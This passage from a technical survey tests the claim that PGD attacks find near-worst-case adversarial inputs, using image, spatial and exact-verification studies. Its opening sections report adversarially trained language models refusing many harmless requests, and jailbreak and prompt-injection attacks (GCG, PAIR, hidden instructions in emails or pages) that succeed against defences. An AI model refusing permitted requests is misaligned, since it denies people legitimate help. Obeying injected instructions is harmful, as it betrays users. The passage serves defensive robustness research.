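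| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with GCG texts | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Training on embedding changes protected Zephyr fairly well against GCG but poorly against PAIR, while training on rewritten texts did the reverse. A suffix attack leaves the request in place and adds tokens, whereas a rewritten request may share few words with the original and lie far outside any small ball around it. So robustness to embedding changes carried over to the kind of text change that alters the original wording least. R2D2 resisted GCG completely, but PAP succeeded against it on 65.0% of requests, the usual pattern when a model overfits to its training attack.

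Combining the two kinds of change in one example worked better than alternating them. The attack also had to keep up with the model. When the researchers generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the untrained model, the share of requests that at least one attack broke rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The table gives 15.0% for Zephyr where the text gives 12.5%, a difference of one request.)

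Six successes in 40 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%, so the small differences in the table mean little. Evaluations of the same model can also disagree sharply. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests with the CAT version of Zephyr and on 40% with R2D2. *MixAT* reports the reverse order, with 42.5% for the released CAT model and 7.5% for R2D2. Neither paper resolves the disagreement, but the formatting that marks off the user's message may be one reason, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's refusals depend heavily on it.

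Some of the measured robustness comes from refusing too much. On 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, undefended Llama 3 complied with 98.0%, the CAT version with 48.4% and the MixAT version with 40.0%. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed a related shortcut, in which their models and R2D2 tended to refuse requests in the grammatical style of the training data, harmful or not, and to accept the same requests in another style. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to train on inputs closer to the full range a model will meet.

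### Back to searching over text

More computing power and better search methods have made training on real text more practical. There is some evidence that the search can take less computation than the attack it defends against. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments from 2025 in which training on suffixes of one length protected a model against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length.

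*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained on text to defend against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads. The best earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on a fixed template of injected instructions. It let through fewer than 10% of fixed attacks, but attacks that adapt to the model succeeded more than 95% of the time. SLIDE training produced the same kind of false robustness on images for a similar reason, because the training attack explored a tiny part of the perturbation set.

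Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed template with a search based on PAIR. Their training attack uses a language model to propose up to 240 injections per example, keeps the most effective one, and repeats this as the defended model changes. They also used a new training loss. With 800 attempts per task, an adaptive attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against an open 27-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

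The stronger training attack alone cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The three test attacks were more sophisticated than the training attack, so the model had learned to resist more than one search procedure. But all three work by querying the model. Chen and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the model's weights from their main threat model, because gradient attacks on text tend to produce unreadable strings that a filter can catch, though they report improved robustness to GCG in an appendix.

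## What the failures show about the universality claim

Whether these failures refute the universality claim depends on how strongly one reads it. Madry et al. proposed it as a conjecture in a paper that focused on L∞ sets. Because their PGD restarts ended at similar losses, they expected that an attacker who uses only gradients "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD", but they did not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

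There are three ways to read the claim:

- The L∞ reading is that PGD finds inputs close to the worst case in L∞ sets, for the kinds of networks that people train.
- The any-norm reading is that PGD does the same in L1, L0 and other sets, once it has a step and a projection for them.
- The every-attack reading is that a network that resists PGD resists every attack in the same threat set, including attacks that use no gradients.

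The seven cases count against different readings.

| Case | Reading it counts against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks on images | any norm | One PGD-style attack did far more damage than another |
| L1 training on CIFAR-10 | any norm | A network resisted the version of PGD it trained on and failed against a better one |
| MNIST models with masked gradients | every attack | Searches without gradients succeeded where PGD failed |
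| Few-pixel attacks | any norm, every attack | PGD got stuck on poor pixels, and random search often did better |
| Few-pixel training | any norm, every attack | Networks trained on sPGD were much weaker against random search |
| Binary, tabular and graph data | every attack | A genetic search broke traffic classifiers that the gradient attack could not |
| Text | every attack | Gradient attacks missed most of the solutions that brute force had found |

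None of the cases contradicts the universality claim if it is read as covering only L∞ sets. The masked MNIST model supports that reading, because a gradient-free attack within its L∞ set did less damage than PGD. The claim still depends on PGD being well tuned, since a fixed step size or a vanishing cross-entropy gradient can weaken the attack in L∞ sets too.

### Two attacks with the same gradients

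The best argument against reading the universality claim as covering any norm is that the network Croce and Hein trained on SLIDE had almost no robustness to L1-APGD, even though both attacks use only gradients to search the same threat set.

A first-order attack needs a rule for turning gradients into changes to the input. In L∞ sets the standard rule, a sign step followed by clipping, works well enough that "PGD" nearly specifies the attack. In L1 sets the textbook step is so slow that researchers replaced it, and they chose different replacements. An evaluator therefore can't establish that a model is robust to first-order attacks by running only one of them.

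Limiting the universality claim to the best version of PGD would protect it but make it much less useful, because in 2019 nobody could tell from SLIDE's results that a better version existed.

### What restarts and loss curves can show

Restarts did not expose the problem. With ten restarts, SLIDE lowered the accuracy of one L2-trained CIFAR-10 network from 48.8% to 41.5%, but a single run of L1-APGD lowered it to 37.1%. Ten runs of L1-APGD, five with each of two loss functions, lowered it to 31.1%.

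Thousands of SLIDE runs could all end at the same loss because they found the worst inputs or because they all searched the same part of the set.

Madry et al. partially guarded against this by measuring the distances and angles between the points where their L∞ runs ended. The distances were close to those between random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90 degrees, so the runs had not all converged on one region. The loss dropped in the middle of the line between two end points, which confirmed that the maxima were separate.

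The same check would not have caught the fault in SLIDE, because two perturbations that change different pixels are at right angles no matter how similar their sparsity. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured sparsity directly, as the L1 norm of a perturbation divided by its L2 norm. They compared Auto-PGD with their own gradient attack, PWCF, which uses a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. On 500 ImageNet images, the two attacks produced perturbations of different sparsity even with the same norm and loss function, and those from PWCF varied more in sparsity. Combining both attacks' results gave a lower robust accuracy than either attack alone in every norm they tested.

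Liang and colleagues' explanation is that, for many images, the usual radius is much larger than the smallest successful perturbation. At an L1 radius of 12, a large region of the threat set may lie across the decision boundary, and it can contain both sparse and dense perturbations. Each algorithm tends to end in its own part of that region. They recommend combining as many kinds of solver as possible, but add that the number of patterns may be infinite, in which case no collection of attacks would give a fully reliable figure.

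The shape of the loss curve during an attack is also weak evidence. Madry et al. reported that the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps, as if the attack had converged. In 2026, Durgule tested how much can be learned about a model from such curves. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, once without attacks, once against L∞ perturbations of radius 0.1, and once against perturbations of radius 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, he recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first misclassified the image.

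The loss curves and the gradient similarities looked much the same for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished the models better. A smooth curve that levels off therefore does not show that a network is robust. The study provides less evidence on whether PGD misses the worst case, because Durgule measured robust accuracy with PGD itself, only in L∞ sets and on one small architecture.

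### How much of the claim survives

Madry et al. named broader notions of similarity between images as a direction for future research, so a failure in L1 or L0 sets contradicts an extension they did not test rather than the universality claim itself.

L1-APGD is stronger evidence for the defence, because it is itself a projected gradient attack and it closed most of the gap that SLIDE had left. At radius 12, Croce and Hein compared ten runs of L1-APGD with the full L1-AutoAttack ensemble. On eleven of their twelve CIFAR-10 models, the extra attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. These results fit well with a revised any-norm reading, that some carefully built gradient attack comes close to the worst case in L1 sets.

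For L2 sets, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD ends close to a local maximum of the loss if the network is wide enough and the radius is small enough. The required width grows with the number of inputs $d$ as $d^{5/2}$, which for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image is about 520 million units, before any constant factor. The theorem also guarantees only a local maximum, so a much higher one could exist elsewhere in the set.

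The defence fails for models that mask their gradients. On the twelfth CIFAR-10 model, whose gradients were heavily masked, the full ensemble lowered accuracy from 27.2% to 16.9%. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, where the gradient-free Pointwise Attack did far more damage than SLIDE, a better L1 step would probably not have helped. L1-APGD begins by changing a fifth of the pixels, about 157 on MNIST. At radius 10, each would change by about 0.06, or by 0.19 if the attack started at three times the radius. Both values are below 0.3, where the network's threshold filters begin to respond.

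The MNIST result does not strictly contradict the conjecture, because the Pointwise Attack does not use gradients. But Madry et al. also argued that the guarantee would be even stronger against attackers with less information, such as one who can only evaluate the network on chosen inputs. On the masked MNIST network, an attacker without gradients did better than one with them.

Anyone who can run PGD on a network can also run attacks that don't use gradients, such as the Pointwise Attack or Square Attack. For models with masked gradients, the conjecture therefore holds only if it is restricted to attackers who follow the gradient, and a defender cannot assume that attackers will restrict themselves this way.

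This also weakens an analogy that Madry et al. drew with cryptography, where a system has to resist only attackers with limited computing time. A restriction to gradient methods limits the attacker's choice of algorithm instead, and the excluded algorithms can require little computing time. In L1-AutoAttack, Square Attack evaluates the network 5,000 times per image, which is feasible for anyone who can run PGD with several restarts.

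### Rotations and translations

In most of these cases, the only way to check an attack is to run a stronger one. Rotating and shifting an image is an exception, because three numbers describe every allowed change: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. An attacker can try a fine grid of combinations and come close to the true worst case.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid attack tried 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, for 775 combinations. Their gradient attack adjusted the angle and the two shifts with 200 steps of PGD from a random start, with each step covering 1% of the allowed range. A third attack, worst-of-10, tried ten random combinations and kept the most harmful.

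The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column is for a single random rotation and shift.

| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
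| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts in training | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on every network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient attack lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random guess did. An evaluator who relied on the gradient attack would have reported 62.7% accuracy for a network that grid search reduced to 2.8%.

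The allowed changes form a three-dimensional box, and clipping projects onto a box exactly, so the step and the projection cannot be the cause. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many local maxima with low values. On MNIST they found fewer local maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the attack no useful direction. They suggest that having so few dimensions makes the problem worse. An L∞ attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072 values, so it can usually find a change that still raises the loss, while an attack that can change only three has few ways to leave a poor maximum.

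The grid only approximates the worst case, since a harmful angle could lie between two grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly. It also confirms that grid search finds more adversarial rotations and shifts than first-order methods.

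Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, three of the researchers who proposed the universality claim, also worked on this study. It contrasts rotations and shifts with small pixel changes, for which first-order methods had worked reliably. The any-norm reading therefore cannot extend to every threat set with a simple shape, because a gradient attack can fail on a badly behaved loss even when it handles the set's geometry exactly.

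The failure also affects training, because the gradient attack is too weak to train on. A full grid would make training 100 to 1,000 times slower, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random changes, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, this gave 69.2% accuracy under the grid, compared with 58.9% for training on random rotations and shifts.

### Exact minimal changes on a small network

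The L∞ reading of the claim can also be checked against a known answer. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance of an input or proves that none exists. By repeating the query at different distances, they could find the smallest adversarial change to within 0.001.

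The solver is slow, so the networks were tiny. Carlini and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with three 24-unit layers, in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They tried to turn each of ten test digits into each of the nine other classes. The gradient attack was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to reach the target class. It is a first-order attack, but a different one from PGD.

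On the adversarially trained network, the solver finished 81 of the 90 L∞ problems, and the exact answers were on average 11.6% better than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues saw this as support for the universality claim. But some errors were much larger than the average. For one digit, a 9, the exact minimal changes were 21% to 47% better than the attack's, depending on the target class. If these percentages are relative to the attack's result, a reported minimum of 0.20 would correspond to a true minimum between about 0.11 and 0.16. An evaluation with this attack at radius 0.17 would then count the digit as robust when it is not.

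For this digit, the gradient initially led away from the nearest adversarial example for most target classes, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent reached it. Taking random steps first did not help significantly. Madry et al. had said their restarts could not exclude isolated better solutions like this one. An attack that did poorly for one target class also tended to do poorly for the others, so trying all nine classes protects less against a miss than nine independent attempts would.

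The exact distances also show that adversarial training produced real robustness. On the 35 problems that the solver finished for both networks, the average minimal change rose from 0.039 to 0.165. This result holds against every attack on those inputs, including attacks that don't use gradients. In 7 of the 35, however, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

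In L1 sets, the attack was on average 6.3% from the exact answer on the 64 problems that the solver finished for the adversarially trained network. On the larger MNIST network, by contrast, masked gradients misled L1 attacks. A plausible reason for the difference is that a first layer with only 24 units cannot apply a separate threshold to each of 784 pixels. The experiments therefore support the L∞ reading on average for small networks, but they provide little evidence about how often a large network conceals a digit like the 9.

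### Danskin's theorem and a biased attack

An attack that misses the worst case can also send training in the wrong direction. For one training example, write the worst-case loss as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes. Danskin's theorem describes how φ changes when the parameters move in a direction $h$. If $S$ is closed and bounded and the gradient of $L$ with respect to θ is continuous, then

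$$\phi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ contains every change that reaches the maximum. If there is only one such change, the formula reduces to the rule that adversarial training uses, the gradient of $L$ at the worst input. The reason is that a small move in θ barely changes which input is worst, so near θ the function φ behaves like the loss at that one input.

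Everything in the formula refers to true maximizers. Suppose there are only two allowed changes, A and B, and the network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both currently zero. The losses are

$$L_A = 1 + 3a + b, \qquad L_B = 2 - a + b$$

The worst case is B, with a loss of 2. A biased attack that always returns A gives the gradient (3, 1), and a training step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (−0.3, −0.1). The loss at A falls from 1 to 0, while the loss at B rises from 2 to 2.2. The training loss is now as low as it can be, but the network is less robust. A step based on B would have moved the parameters to (0.1, −0.1) and lowered the worst-case loss to 1.8.

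Madry et al. recognized that PGD reaches only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set $S'$ inside $S$, so by the theorem, training on it lowers the worst-case loss over $S'$. In the example, $S'$ contains only A. The argument is correct, but it doesn't cover inputs outside $S'$.

This matters more when $S'$ leaves out the same perturbations throughout training. Madry et al. started PGD from a new random point each time an image came up again, so an input missed in one epoch could be found in the next, and occasional misses can average out over training. SLIDE's $S'$ excluded denser perturbations in every epoch, so those misses could not average out, and nothing in the training loss discouraged the network from becoming vulnerable to them.

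Maini and colleagues point out that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact. Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal attack can give the training step a misleading gradient.

Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that training lowers the worst-case loss. Madry et al. had drawn a corollary from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any true maximizer lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample, showing that the corollary can fail when several changes tie for the maximum. In the example, let $L_B = 1 - a + b$, so that A and B both have a loss of 1. An attack that returns A is now exactly right, but the same training step lowers the loss at A to 0 and raises the loss at B to 1.2. With a smaller step $t$, the loss at B still rises, to $1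 + 2t$.

Madry et al. proved that φ rises along the gradient at a maximizer and wrongly concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. When maximizers tie, φ can rise in both directions, as the absolute value function does at zero. A useful step has to lower the loss at every tied maximizer. Latorre and colleagues' method, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also describes, collects several adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, a quarter of A's gradient plus three quarters of B's gives (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally.

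Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties may be common. In the restart experiment that supports the universality claim, many separate maxima had almost the same loss, and a training step of ordinary size could lower one of them while raising another. So far, this appears to do little harm in practice. Madry et al. saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still performs better than their method on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization, a common technique for rescaling a network's internal values.
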